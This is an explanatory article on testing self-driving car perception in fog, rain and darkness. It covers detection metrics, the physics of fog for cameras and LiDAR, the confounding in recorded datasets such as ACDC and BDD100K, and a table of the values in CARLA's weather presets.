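# Preset and fully controllable simulation for testing the perception of self-driving cars

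## How driving perception is tested, and what "preset" and "controllable" mean

A self-driving car's perception system is the software that turns data from cameras and other sensors into a list of objects and their positions, such as a van 30 metres ahead, a cyclist on the right or a stop sign at the corner. The rest of the car's software uses this list to plan and steer, so the car may not brake for a pedestrian who is missing from it. Fog, rain, glare and darkness can make the list less accurate. Perception robustness is how well the system stays accurate when the light, weather or scene changes. Engineers measure it on recordings of real drives or in a simulator, a program that draws an artificial street and feeds the images to the perception system.

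Simulators usually come with ready-made weather conditions. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator common in research, has a menu of them, with names such as "HardRainNight". Each is a preset, a bundle of settings that the developers chose in advance. CARLA also lets testers choose values for individual settings. Testers who do this cannot answer the same questions as testers who pick from the menu, even if both use the same simulator.

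### What the sensors measure

A camera records the colour and brightness of light from each direction but doesn't measure distance. A LiDAR fires pulses of near-infrared laser light and times the echoes to produce a cloud of points at precise distances. Radar sends out radio waves, typically at 24 to 77 GHz, and uses their reflections to measure an object's distance, speed and direction. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (Zhang, Carballo and colleagues, 2021) calls the camera irreplaceable but also one of the sensors most vulnerable to bad weather.

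A detector, now usually a neural network trained on labelled examples, uses these data to produce boxes around objects. In a photograph, the box is a rectangle with a class, such as "car" or "pedestrian". In three dimensions, it also has a position, a size and a heading. Tracking software then follows each box over time to work out where the object is going.

The weather a detector must cope with depends on the car's operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and light in which it is meant to work. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, includes environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions in its definition of the term. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, uses almost the same wording and credits it to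 SAE J3016, the engineering standard that sets out the levels of driving automation. Zhang and colleagues report that the University of Michigan's driverless shuttle stopped running whenever rain or snow kept its windshield wipers going continuously. A test for that shuttle could leave out downpours, but a car that will drive through fog at night must be tested in those conditions.

### Counting hits and misses

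A tester scores a detector by comparing its boxes with labels, which are the correct boxes for the same scene. A box that matches a real object is a hit, a box that matches nothing is a false alarm, and a real object without a box is a miss. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found, or hits / (hits + misses). Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that were right, or hits / (hits + false alarms).

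Suppose a street has ten cars and the detector reports eight boxes, six on cars and two on shadows. It has six hits, two false alarms and four misses, so precision is 6/8 = 0.75 and recall is 6/10 = 0.60. For pedestrians and cyclists, a miss is worse than a false alarm, so *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) treats recall as more critical than precision.

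Precision and recall both depend on a confidence cutoff, below which the tester discards the detector's boxes. If the tester keeps only the three most confident boxes and all three are correct, precision rises to 1.0 and recall drops to 0.30. Average precision avoids the choice of a single cutoff by measuring the area under the curve of precision against recall as the cutoff moves from strict to lax. If the two false alarms rank fourth and seventh in confidence, precision at the six hits is 1, 1, 1, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.75. The simplest way to compute the area is to add these values and divide by the ten cars, which gives 0.54. The four cars the detector never reported add nothing to the sum, so average precision cannot exceed the highest recall the detector reaches. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the mean of the average precisions for each object class.

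Benchmarks differ in what they count as a match. *nuScenes* (2019), which introduced a widely used dataset of recorded drives, accepts a box if its centre is close enough to the true centre on the ground. It uses limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres and averages the results. Other tests require the two boxes to overlap, often by at least half of the area or volume they cover together. mAP scores from different schemes are therefore not directly comparable. The nuScenes rules also exclude any labelled object that returned no LiDAR or radar signal, according to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026). An object that bad weather hid from both sensors would therefore be left out instead of counted as a miss.

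Recall and precision can also change separately, and mAP combines them. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, a dataset made with CARLA, tested a camera detector trained on clear images on the same scenes with and without fog. In the thickest fog, mAP fell from 0.692 to 0.272. Recall fell from 0.623 to 0.253, while precision fell only from 0.808 to 0.689, so the detector's main failure was missing vehicles. In the lightest fog, precision rose slightly to 0.818, while recall fell to 0.558.

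### How a simulator makes an image and its labels

A game engine, the software that draws video games, stores a street as data: three-dimensional shapes with positions, surface materials, lamps, a sun, and air with some amount of haze. To make a frame, it places a virtual camera in the street and works out which surface lies behind each pixel. It computes that surface's colour from the material and the light falling on it, then applies effects such as fog. *A Survey on Simulators for Testing Self-Driving Cars* (Kaur, Taghavi and colleagues, 2021) notes that CARLA runs on one of these engines, Unreal Engine, and counts object labels among the things any useful simulator must supply.

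Those labels take almost no extra work to produce, because the engine placed the van in the street and already has the van's class, size and position. It can write them out alongside the image. With a real recording, a person or another program has to estimate the box from the sensor data, and fog makes that estimate unreliable.

A simulator can draw an exact box around a car that no camera on the street could find, such as one parked behind a building. Panwar and colleagues therefore label a vehicle only if it is within 100 metres and at least five simulated LiDAR points hit it. When they checked this filter against CARLA's pixel-by-pixel labels, it kept at least 99% of vehicles out to about 40 metres but 87.8% overall, mostly because distant vehicles return too few points. They also use the same labels for the clear and foggy versions of a scene, so cars 80 metres away still count as targets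 when visibility is 50 metres. Part of the fall in recall to 0.253 therefore comes from vehicles that the fog had made practically invisible to any camera.

### Conditions found, picked or set

In experimental design, a factor is something that a test varies, such as fog, and a level is one of the values it takes, such as a visibility of 50 metres. JMP's *Key Concepts for Design of Experiments* illustrates the terms with a cleaning process for titanium parts, where bath time is a factor and 10 and 30 minutes are its levels. Confounding occurs when two factors change together, so that nobody can tell their effects apart. ReliaSoft's *DOE Glossary* calls such effects "aliased".

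Recorded data is usually confounded. If a detector scores worse on foggy recordings than on clear ones, the fog may be the cause, but so may other differences between the recordings. Mohamed and Huang (2026) point out in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* that foggy streets usually have fewer vehicles and pedestrians, and so fewer objects per frame. If the foggy drives also took place at dawn, low light could also have lowered the score.

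With recorded data, the tester can only use the conditions that were recorded. The nuScenes collection holds 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras, a LiDAR and five radars. Its light and sensor noise are real, unlike a simulator's, but the tester cannot drive one of those streets again with the same traffic and half the rain. Real datasets also typically lack visibility labels, so the tester often does not know how bad the weather was. According to *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026), this makes them unsuitable for controlled evaluation.

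With presets, the tester picks the conditions from a list. This is useful because the same street can now appear under two kinds of weather, with exact labels in both. But switching presets may change the sun, clouds and rain at once, so their effects are confounded again. And if the list offers only light rain and hard rain, the tester cannot find the point between them at which a detector begins to fail.

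In fully controllable simulation, the tester can change any one light, weather, scene or sensor value while keeping the others fixed, and can repeat the same settings. This lets the tester compare paired scenes, which are versions of one scene that differ in a single factor. The tester can also use a factorial design, which tests every combination of the chosen values, to find out whether fog impairs perception more at night than during the day.

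"Preset" and "fully controllable" describe ways of running a test, and CARLA supports both. *FogDrive* combines them, using CARLA's default preset for daytime scenes and setting the sun's altitude to −90 degrees for night scenes. Each scene has one clear version and three foggy ones with identical geometry and traffic, which isolates the effect of fog. Day and night are separate scenes, each with its own random starting point and random traffic, so comparing the dataset's day and night scores is much less controlled than comparing its fog levels.

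### The physics of fog

A controlled test needs a fog setting that means something outside the simulator. For camera images the usual basis is a law that Koschmieder published in 1924. It gives the brightness I of a pixel as

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−β·d)

Here J is the brightness the pixel would have in clear air, and A is the atmospheric light, which droplets scatter towards the camera. The transmission t is the share of the object's own light that reaches the camera, d is the distance to the object, and β is the attenuation coefficient, which is larger in thicker fog. Fog dims the object's own light and adds grey light to it. For example, a dark car with J = 0.1, seen from 25 metres against a foggy sky with A = 0.8, in fog with β = 0.06 per metre, has t = exp(−1.5) = 0.22 and I = 0.1 × 0.22 + 0.8 × 0.78 = 0.64. The car would look nearly black in clear air, but in this fog it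 is a pale grey not much darker than the sky behind it.

Subtracting A from both sides of the law leaves I − A = (J − A)·t, so the object's contrast with the sky shrinks by exactly the factor t. Visibility V is the distance at which that contrast falls to 5% of its clear-air value. Setting t = 0.05 gives

exp(−β·V) = 1/20, so V = ln(20)/β ≈ 3/β

With β = 0.06 per metre, V = 2.996/0.06, or about 50 metres. Meteorologists call it fog when visibility drops below one kilometre, which corresponds to a β of about 0.003 per metre.

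The 5% threshold is a convention. *Measurement of Visibility*, a chapter of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) measurement guide, records that Koschmieder proposed 2%, which would raise the visibility in the same fog from 50 metres to 65. The higher threshold suits aviation because pilots have to pick out runway markings that contrast less with their surroundings than a black object does with the sky. The law also assumes even illumination along the whole line of sight. Headlamps break that assumption at night, so the formula is less reliable after dark than on a grey morning. WMO also advises more care with visibility figures when the cause is rain or snow rather than fog.

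*Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) applied the law to photographs of streets. It assumed uniform fog and judged the results a good substitute for real fog as long as the distance for each pixel was accurate. Depth data from real recordings usually have gaps and errors. A simulator provides the exact distance for every pixel, and *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) made use of this with artificial street scenes. *FogDrive* applies the same method to CARLA's depth images.

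LiDAR light crosses the fog twice. By the Beer–Lambert law, a pulse keeps the share exp(−α·R) of its power on the way to an object at range R, and the echo keeps the same share on the way back. Fog therefore multiplies the returned power by exp(−2α·R), on top of the weakening with distance that also happens in clear air. The coefficient α plays the same role here as β does for the camera, and *FogDrive* derives visibility from it in the same way. *FogDrive* takes its LiDAR model from *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2021), which instead uses β for the light that droplets scatter back to the sensor.

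The return trip makes a large difference, as the three fog levels in *FogDrive* show when put through both formulas:

| Attenuation per metre | Visibility | Camera contrast left at 25 m | Camera contrast left at 50 m | LiDAR echo left at 25 m | LiDAR echo left at 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.018 | about 165 m | 64% | 41% | 41% | 17% |
| 0.030 | about 100 m | 47% | 22% | 22% | 5% |
| 0.060 | about 50 m | 22% | 5% | 5% | 0.2% |

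A LiDAR echo falls to 5% of its clear-air strength at half the visibility distance. Panwar and colleagues got essentially no returns beyond about 36 metres in the thickest fog. At that distance, the formula gives an echo with 1.3% of its clear-air strength.

Fog also adds false points. Droplets reflect some of each pulse, and when their echo is stronger than the object's, the sensor reports a point in mid-air at the wrong distance. In one case that Hahner and colleagues computed, thick fog returned a stronger echo than a solid object 30 metres away. In recordings made in real fog, they found these false points mainly towards open space, where no nearby hill or wall sends back a stronger echo.

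Fog barely affects radar, because radar waves at 77 GHz are about 4 millimetres long, while fog droplets measure only about 1 to 40 thousandths of a millimetre. Panwar and colleagues therefore did not add fog to the radar data in *FogDrive*, reasoning that doing so would introduce an error that real radar does not have.

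## Recorded driving datasets and weather effects added to them

A car that collects data on public roads records whatever weather it meets. Researchers later pick out the frames with fog, rain, snow or darkness and compare a detector's score on them with its score on clear frames. Such frames are scarce, and they usually differ from the clear frames in other ways too. Other researchers add weather to clear recordings by computer. This keeps the scene the same but reproduces only some of the changes that real weather causes.

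### How much bad weather the datasets contain

The nuScenes cars drove in sun, rain and cloud, by day and by night, but the *nuScenes* paper lists no fog. BDD100K is a larger video collection from New York and San Francisco. In *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Wang and colleagues (2021) report that 40% of the images in BDD100K's object-detection set were taken at night. They also checked by hand the 10,000 BDD100K images that have a class label for every pixel, and found fog in 23.

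They made their own dataset, ACDC, in response to that shortage, driving around Switzerland for several days and keeping only the stretches with intense fog, rain, snow or darkness. Panwar and colleagues describe Seeing Through Fog, which covers about 10,000 km of driving recorded with cameras, LiDAR, radar and infrared sensors, some of it in natural fog and snow. DAWN is the smallest of the five. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, count 1,027 released images, all from real traffic in bad weather.

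| Dataset | Images | Bad weather and darkness among them |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes (labelled frames) | 40,000 | about 7,800 rain, 4,600 night |
| BDD100K (pixel-labelled part) | 10,000 | 765 snow, 345 night, 213 rain, 23 fog |
| ACDC | 8,012 | 1,006 night, 1,000 each of fog, rain and snow |
| Seeing Through Fog | about 13,000 | fog and snow |
| DAWN | 1,027 | all of them: fog, rain, snow and sand |

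Panwar and colleagues class the fog in both ACDC and Seeing Through Fog as uncalibrated, so its visibility is unknown.

Bad weather also makes images harder to label accurately. According to Sakaridis and colleagues, BDD100K's annotators treated adverse images like clear ones, and the labels contain severe errors. ACDC's annotators first labelled only what they could identify with certainty, then filled in the rest using the surrounding video and a clear photograph of the same place. Each image took 3.3 hours on average. The clear photograph shows where fixed features such as kerbs are, but it doesn't help annotators label a car that was there only on the foggy day.

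### What else changes when fog arrives

People recording driving data cannot choose where or when fog occurs. It tends to form overnight over low, damp ground and clear during the morning, so foggy recordings over-represent certain places and times, as well as emptier streets.

The traffic in ACDC differs a good deal between conditions. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports 401 trucks and 238 pedestrians in the 490 foggy images it used, but only 22 trucks and 829 pedestrians in the 487 night images. Perhaps the foggy drives included more motorway. A detector that is better at trucks than at pedestrians would get different scores on these two sets even if the air and the light were identical.

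The size of the resulting error is easy to underestimate. Take an invented example, in which a detector misses 10% of cars in town and 30% in the country, where they are farther away, and fog has no effect on it at all. Suppose that 80% of the clear frames come from town but only 20% of the foggy ones do, and that every frame has the same number of cars. The miss rates are then

clear: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%

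foggy: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 30% = 26%

The detector seems to miss nearly twice as many cars in fog, and the tester wrongly blames the fog. The opposite error is also possible. If the two mixes were swapped and fog really added 12 percentage points to the miss rate everywhere, the miss rate would be 26% in the clear frames and 0.8 × 22% + 0.2 × 42% = 26% in the foggy frames. The comparison would then hide a serious weakness in fog.

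Comparing town images only with town images, and country with country, accounts for recorded differences such as the type of road, but not for unrecorded ones such as how far away the cars were or how dirty the lens was. It also reduces the data available for each comparison. Splitting BDD100K's 23 foggy images by type of road and time of day would leave only a handful in each group.

### The same road in clear weather

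ACDC matches locations more closely than the other recorded datasets here. For every adverse recording, the team drove exactly the same route again on a clear day and used GPS positions to pair the frames. Each of the 4,006 adverse images is paired with a clear-day image taken from roughly the same spot, and 1,503 of the clear-day images have labels. If testers use these pairs, the adverse and clear images they compare have the same mix of town and country.

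The two drives show the same road and buildings but different traffic, because they took place on different days. The team also mounted the camera in front of the windshield for night and clear recordings but behind it for fog, rain and snow, so the glass could cause part of any drop in performance in those three conditions.

Sakaridis and colleagues tested two detectors, Faster R-CNN and FCOS, that had learned from Cityscapes, a collection of clear daytime street photographs. These are the mAP scores, with a box counting as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half:

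| ACDC test images | Faster R-CNN | FCOS |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.259 | 0.263 |
| Snow | 0.292 | 0.284 |
| Rain | 0.239 | 0.226 |
| Fog | 0.197 | 0.220 |
| Night | 0.144 | 0.144 |

Both detectors scored higher in snow than in clear weather. For cars alone, Faster R-CNN scored 0.668 in snow and 0.454 on the clear images. Dark cars may stand out against white ground, and the cars in the snowy drives may also have been closer or less crowded together. The comparison is also uncertain because the clear score of 0.259 pools the clear images paired with all four conditions, not just those from the snowy routes.

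A different task on the same dataset gave the opposite result. When a network called DeepLabv2 had to assign a class to every pixel, its score fell from 51.7 out of 100 on clear images to 40.2 in snow. Much of that task concerns roads, pavements and buildings, which stay the same when the route is driven a second time. Snow also covers the boundary between road and pavement, which Sakaridis and colleagues think is why networks confuse the two. The pairing is therefore most useful for the fixed parts of a scene. It leaves much of the confounding in place for cars and pedestrians, which matter most to a detector.

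### Detectors trained on clear days and tested in bad weather

In a recent example of such testing, Mahin and colleagues trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K to detect cars, buses, trucks and people. Three were YOLO models, which predict all their boxes in a single pass. The other two were Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that may hold an object and then classifies them, and DETR, which uses a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. They then measured the detectors' mAP on 3,563 other clear images from BDD100K and on ACDC's fog, rain, snow and night images.

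They report each result as the percentage of its clear-weather mAP that the detector lost. They also combine the results for the four ACDC conditions into a Weather Robustness Index, which is the average mAP on those conditions divided by the mAP on clear BDD100K images, so a detector that lost no mAP would score 1.

| Detector | Clear mAP | Fog drop | Rain drop | Snow drop | Night drop | Index |
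|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.60 | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% | 0.73 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.67 | 0% | 25% | 23% | 53% | 0.75 |
| YOLO11m | 0.68 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% | 0.75 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.56 | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% | 0.80 |
| DETR | 0.28 | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% | 0.69 |

Every drop in Mahin and colleagues' table reflects a change of dataset as well as a change of weather. The clear scores come from images of American streets and the adverse scores from images of Swiss streets, with different cameras, traffic and annotators. Mahin and colleagues argue that training only on clear scenes isolates the effect of the weather, but this rules out earlier training on fog, not differences between the datasets. ACDC's labelled clear images could have separated the two effects, but the study reports no scores on them.

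Results from Sakaridis and colleagues give a rough idea of how much a change of dataset can matter. On ACDC's clear images, a Faster R-CNN trained on Cityscapes scored 0.259, while one trained on ACDC's own clear images scored 0.309. Both training sets were recorded in good weather, so a change of camera and streets was enough to produce this gap. On the adverse images, the corresponding scores were 0.208 and 0.277, a somewhat wider gap.

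The results in the fog column are also suspect. Three of the five detectors scored higher in fog than in clear weather, Faster R-CNN by about 7%. The formula for the drop records any such gain as zero. Fog doesn't make vehicles easier to see, so something else about the foggy images must have helped. For people, all five detectors lost between 9% and 13% in fog, which is closer to what the physics would suggest. None of the five shows a drop for buses, but that result is based on only 23 buses.

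Small samples also affect the night column. All four classes count equally towards mAP, whether a class has 2,000 examples or 22. At night, YOLO11m lost 22% of its score for cars, but 91% for trucks and 78% for buses. Trucks and buses account for nearly three quarters of its overall fall, although the night data contains only 22 trucks and 57 buses. Each YOLO model detected five of the trucks, and detecting a sixth would have raised recall by almost five percentage points. The study lists 1,661 rain images, but ACDC contains only 1,000, of which 500 have public labels, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

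The index favours detectors that score low in clear conditions, because it divides by the clear score. Faster R-CNN has the highest index, 0.80, but YOLO11m had a higher mAP in all four adverse conditions (fog, rain, snow and darkness).

The finding that night is the hardest condition is better supported. It holds for all five detectors and for both cars and trucks, and both detectors that Sakaridis and colleagues tested did worst at night within ACDC. Taylor and colleagues found a similar effect within BDD100K. They set a detector's confidence cutoff so that it missed no more than about 20% of objects on clear days. With the same cutoff, it missed 28% to 36% at night. Lowering the cutoff enough to bring the night miss rate back to 20% produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. The streets and traffic still differed between day and night, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

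### Adding weather to clear recordings

A tester can avoid comparing different scenes by adding fog to a clear one. Foggy Cityscapes did this with the Cityscapes photographs, using the fog law and an estimate of the distance at each pixel. Panwar and colleagues give its three fog levels as visibilities of about 600, 300 and 150 metres. The cars, labels and camera in each photograph stay the same, so a difference in score between levels can only come from the added fog.

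Foggy Cityscapes became a common test for methods that help detectors cope with bad weather. One of them, DA Faster R-CNN, trains a detector to produce similar internal features for clear and foggy images. Taylor and colleagues report that it raised mAP on Foggy Cityscapes from 0.188 to 0.276. When Sakaridis and colleagues tested it on real fog from ACDC, it scored 0.173, below the 0.197 of a detector without it. They concluded that the synthetic fog still differs from real adverse conditions. That is plausible, but the low score may also reflect ACDC's different camera and streets, or their use of settings designed for Foggy Cityscapes. A newer method, MIC, did help in the real fog, reaching 0.248.

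Another group of tests, the corruption benchmarks, add computed noise, blur or weather to ordinary photographs at fixed levels of severity, without using distance. ImageNet-C introduced the approach in 2019, and Michaelis and colleagues applied it to object detection the same year. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) collected 38 such effects from the literature and tested 32 of them on driving software. They found that all 32 exposed failures, but note that many of the effects don't resemble any effect of weather.

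To set the severity levels, they strengthened each effect until they could no longer understand the picture, took the level just before that as the maximum, and divided the range into five equal steps. Step 3 of fog is therefore repeatable, but it does not correspond to a particular visibility and is not necessarily as severe as step 3 of snow. Their fog effect reduces the contrast and saturation of the image. In real fog with a visibility of 100 metres, an object 10 metres away keeps 74% of its contrast and one 100 metres away keeps 5%. A filter that ignores distance fades both equally, which is too much for the near object and too little for the far one.

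*RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, December 2025) still uses fixed steps. It adds darkness, brightness, fog, snow, rain and motion blur to nuScenes recordings, each at an easy, a middle and a hard setting, to test systems that plan a path directly from sensor data and text. The score is the average distance between the predicted path and the correct one over the next three seconds, so it measures the whole system and not detection alone.

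Their own system, which uses cameras, LiDAR and radar, had an error of 0.39 metres on the original recordings. With the three steps of darkness, the errors were 0.39, 0.40 and 0.91 metres, and the collision rate rose from 0.14% at the first two steps to 0.46% at the third. Performance dropped sharply somewhere between the second and third steps, but three steps are too few to show where. The main results also average the three errors into a single figure of 0.57 metres, which is well above the first two and well below the third.

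Another problem is that the same fog step, such as "hard", may give the camera and the LiDAR on the same car fog of different thickness. For the LiDAR, Liao and colleagues used the fog simulator of Hahner and colleagues with settings of 0.005, 0.02 and 0.06. If these are attenuation per metre, they correspond to visibilities of about 600, 150 and 50 metres. The camera fog comes from an image-editing library at its severities 1, 3 and 5, with a grey layer on top, and these severities are not tied to a visibility distance. Testing how well one sensor makes up for the other requires the same fog for both.

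### What an added effect leaves untouched

Better formulas and finer steps would fix those faults. Other limits come from the photograph itself, which records only the light that reached the camera when it was taken. Software can alter the pixels, but it can't move the sun or switch on lamps in the recorded scene.

The clearest example is a picture taken at noon and darkened to look like night. It still has the short, sharp shadows of the midday sun, and the street lamps and headlights are off. At night, headlights from oncoming cars would cause glare in the camera, and headlights would light up a pedestrian's legs before the rest of the body. A camera also exposes for longer at night and amplifies a weak signal, which blurs moving objects and adds noise, whereas darkening a daytime image dims its noise along with everything else.

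Adding rain streaks to an image of a dry street leaves the road surface looking dry. A real wet road reflects brake lights and shop windows, and a detector may mistake a reflection for a second vehicle. Adding fog to a sunny photograph leaves sharp shadows under the cars, but real thick fog scatters sunlight enough to make those shadows fade.

The objects in a recorded frame are also fixed. A tester cannot move a cyclist three metres to the left, or put a pedestrian in a dark coat to see whether the detector still finds them. Adding fog to the frame shows how fog affects detection in that scene, but not whether the effect is worse with a low sun behind the fog or for a child standing between parked cars. Testing those cases requires a scene built from geometry and light sources, as in a simulator such as CARLA.

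### The case for recorded data

Recordings contain effects that a simulator leaves out unless someone models them. The droplets, the dirt on the lens, the camera's automatic exposure and the LiDAR's stray echoes are all real and occur together. When a detector fails on a real foggy image, the failure can't be blamed on unrealistic fog. Fog chambers, which produce real fog at a chosen density, keep some of this realism and add control, but only for scenes that fit indoors.

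Real images of adverse conditions are also valuable for training. A Faster R-CNN trained on ACDC's labelled foggy images scored 0.289 in fog, compared with 0.197 for the one trained only on Cityscapes. Some of that gain probably came from adapting to ACDC's camera and streets, but such adaptation is also useful to a car maker whose cars will use one camera in one country.

Confounding matters less for some purposes. In the invented example, 26% is wrong as a measure of fog's effect on the detector, but it may be a correct estimate of the share of cars the detector will miss on foggy drives, if those drives really do take place mostly in the country. A safety estimate for a given operational design domain needs that share, and perfectly controlled scenes cannot supply it without data on how often each kind of scene occurs.

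The argument holds only if the recordings contain roads, traffic and weather in the proportions the car will meet, and the datasets described here were not built that way. The nuScenes team hand-picked 1,000 interesting scenes, with busy junctions, roadworks, jaywalkers and rare vehicles. The ACDC team deliberately left out mild weather and chose images for their complexity and variety. An operator who wants the miss rate for its own foggy routes would have to record those routes, or find out how often each kind of scene occurs on them and reweight the scores.

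## What CARLA's weather presets contain and what they leave out

CARLA lets a tester change the weather while keeping the street and its traffic the same. The quickest way is to pick a preset by name, but the names describe the settings only roughly. For example, "ClearNight" has a fog density of 60 out of 100, while no daytime preset goes above 7.

### Two towns and 18 kinds of weather

CARLA came out of Intel Labs, the Toyota Research Institute and the Computer Vision Center in Barcelona. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced the simulator with two small towns, which had 2.9 and 1.4 km of drivable road, and a library of 40 buildings, 16 vehicle models and 50 pedestrian models. The simulator offered nine kinds of weather, which differed in cloud, rain and puddles, at midday or sunset but not at night. This made 18 combinations, although the paper's supplement names only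 14.

Testers chose the weather by sending the simulator the number of a preset from the list, and CARLA's early settings guide also describes choosing among predefined conditions. The first version had colour cameras and two artificial sensors that gave the exact distance and class of every pixel. It had no LiDAR or radar, so its weather only had to look right in camera images.

### The first benchmark

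Dosovitskiy and colleagues used the simulator to compare three driving systems. The first was a modular pipeline, in which a neural network labels the road and obstacles in the image and hand-written rules control the car. The second was a network trained to imitate about 14 hours of human driving. The third learned by trial and error and completed at most 7% of its drives through traffic.

All three learned to drive in Town 1 in four conditions: clear day, clear sunset, daytime rain and daytime after rain. The tests added a new town and two new conditions, a cloudy day and soft rain at sunset. A drive succeeded if the car reached its destination in time, even if it hit something on the way. The table gives the percentage of successful drives for the easiest and the hardest task.

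| Task | System | Familiar town and weather | New weather | New town | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road, no traffic | Modular | 98 | 100 | 92 | 50 |
| Straight road, no traffic | Imitation | 95 | 98 | 97 | 80 |
| Route through traffic | Modular | 77 | 89 | 24 | 44 |
| Route through traffic | Imitation | 83 | 82 | 38 | 42 |

On the route through traffic, the imitation system's success rate fell by one percentage point in the new weather and by 45 points in the new town. Dosovitskiy and colleagues attribute the difference to the training, which covered four kinds of weather but only one town. The new town, Town 2, also has different textures and 3D models from the training town.

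The new weather may also have been too similar to the old. Soft rain at sunset combines two conditions that had already appeared separately in training, and a cloudy day falls between a clear day and a rainy one. The benchmark contained no darkness or thick fog. The modular pipeline even did better in the new weather, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues attributed to the particular conditions they had chosen. If the test conditions can be easier than the training conditions, a small difference in performance between them is weak evidence of robustness.

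To check whether varied training weather explains the small gap, one could train one copy of a system only in clear weather and another in all four conditions, then test both in the two new conditions. If the first copy did as well as the second, the variety would not explain the gap.

On the straight road, new weather raised the modular pipeline's success rate from 98% to 100% in Town 1 but cut it from 92% to 50% in Town 2. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that the pipeline's perception failed systematically in complex weather in an unfamiliar place. In traffic, however, the pipeline did better in Town 2 in new weather than in familiar weather.

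Some of these differences may be due to chance. The paper reports 25 drives for each combination of task, town and weather group, although a success rate such as 77% is impossible with exactly 25. With about 25 drives, a success rate near 80% has a standard error of 8 percentage points, so chance could easily explain a gap of a few points, but a fall of 45 points is much too large.

### The 22 presets

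CARLA's source code now defines 22 named presets, each a row of 14 numbers, and a "Default" entry with −1 in place of most values. Docs.rs' *carla 0.14.1*, the documentation of a CARLA library for the Rust programming language, lists the same numbers with the name of each setting.

In the table, the sun's height is in degrees above the horizon, and the start of the fog is in metres from the camera. The other columns are on scales from 0 to 100. CARLA calls the "puddles" setting precipitation deposits, and "wetness" is a separate setting for how wet surfaces look.

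| Preset | Sun height | Clouds | Rain | Puddles | Wind | Fog density | Fog start | Wetness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClearNoon | 45 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0.75 | 0 |
| CloudyNoon | 45 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3 | 0.75 | 0 |
| WetNoon | 45 | 5 | 0 | 50 | 10 | 3 | 0.75 | 0 |
| WetCloudyNoon | 45 | 60 | 0 | 50 | 10 | 3 | 0.75 | 0 |
| SoftRainNoon | 45 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 30 | 3 | 0.75 | 0 |
| MidRainyNoon | 45 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 3 | 0.75 | 0 |
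| HardRainNoon | 45 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 7 | 0.75 | 0 |
| ClearSunset | 15 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0.75 | 0 |
| CloudySunset | 15 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3 | 0.75 | 0 |
| WetSunset | 15 | 5 | 0 | 50 | 10 | 2 | 0.75 | 0 |
| WetCloudySunset | 15 | 60 | 0 | 50 | 10 | 2 | 0.75 | 0 |
| SoftRainSunset | 15 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 30 | 2 | 0.75 | 0 |
| MidRainSunset | 15 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 3 | 0.75 | 0 |
| HardRainSunset | 15 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 7 | 0.75 | 0 |
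| ClearNight | −90 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 60 | 75 | 0 |
| CloudyNight | −90 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 60 | 0.75 | 0 |
| WetNight | −90 | 5 | 0 | 50 | 10 | 60 | 75 | 60 |
| WetCloudyNight | −90 | 60 | 0 | 50 | 10 | 60 | 0.75 | 60 |
| SoftRainNight | −90 | 60 | 30 | 50 | 30 | 60 | 0.75 | 60 |
| MidRainyNight | −90 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0.75 | 80 |
| HardRainNight | −90 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 0.75 | 100 |
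| DustStorm | 45 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 2 | 0.75 | 0 |

Four of the six remaining settings, the sun's compass direction and three that govern how air scatters light, are the same in every preset. Dust is 100 in DustStorm and 0 everywhere else. Fog falloff, which controls how quickly fog thins with height, is 1.0 in ClearNight and WetNight and 0.1 in the rest.

Apart from the dust storm, the presets are named for seven kinds of weather at three sun heights, but they are not a true factorial design because the values for a given kind of weather can change with sun height. In hard rain, fog density is 7 at noon and 100 at night, and wetness rises from 0 to 100. Soft rain has 20% cloud by day and 60% at night. Since even hard rain has a wetness of 0 at noon, a driving system tested only on presets would never encounter a wetness above 0 in daylight.

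The three sun heights also leave out the most difficult light. No preset has twilight or a sun just above the horizon, where it shines straight into a camera. A sun at 15 degrees is still well up in the sky, and at −90 degrees it is directly below the ground. The sun's direction is −1 in every preset, and the latest code uses that number as an angle, so the sun is always in the same part of the sky and whether a car meets any glare depends on which way the street runs.

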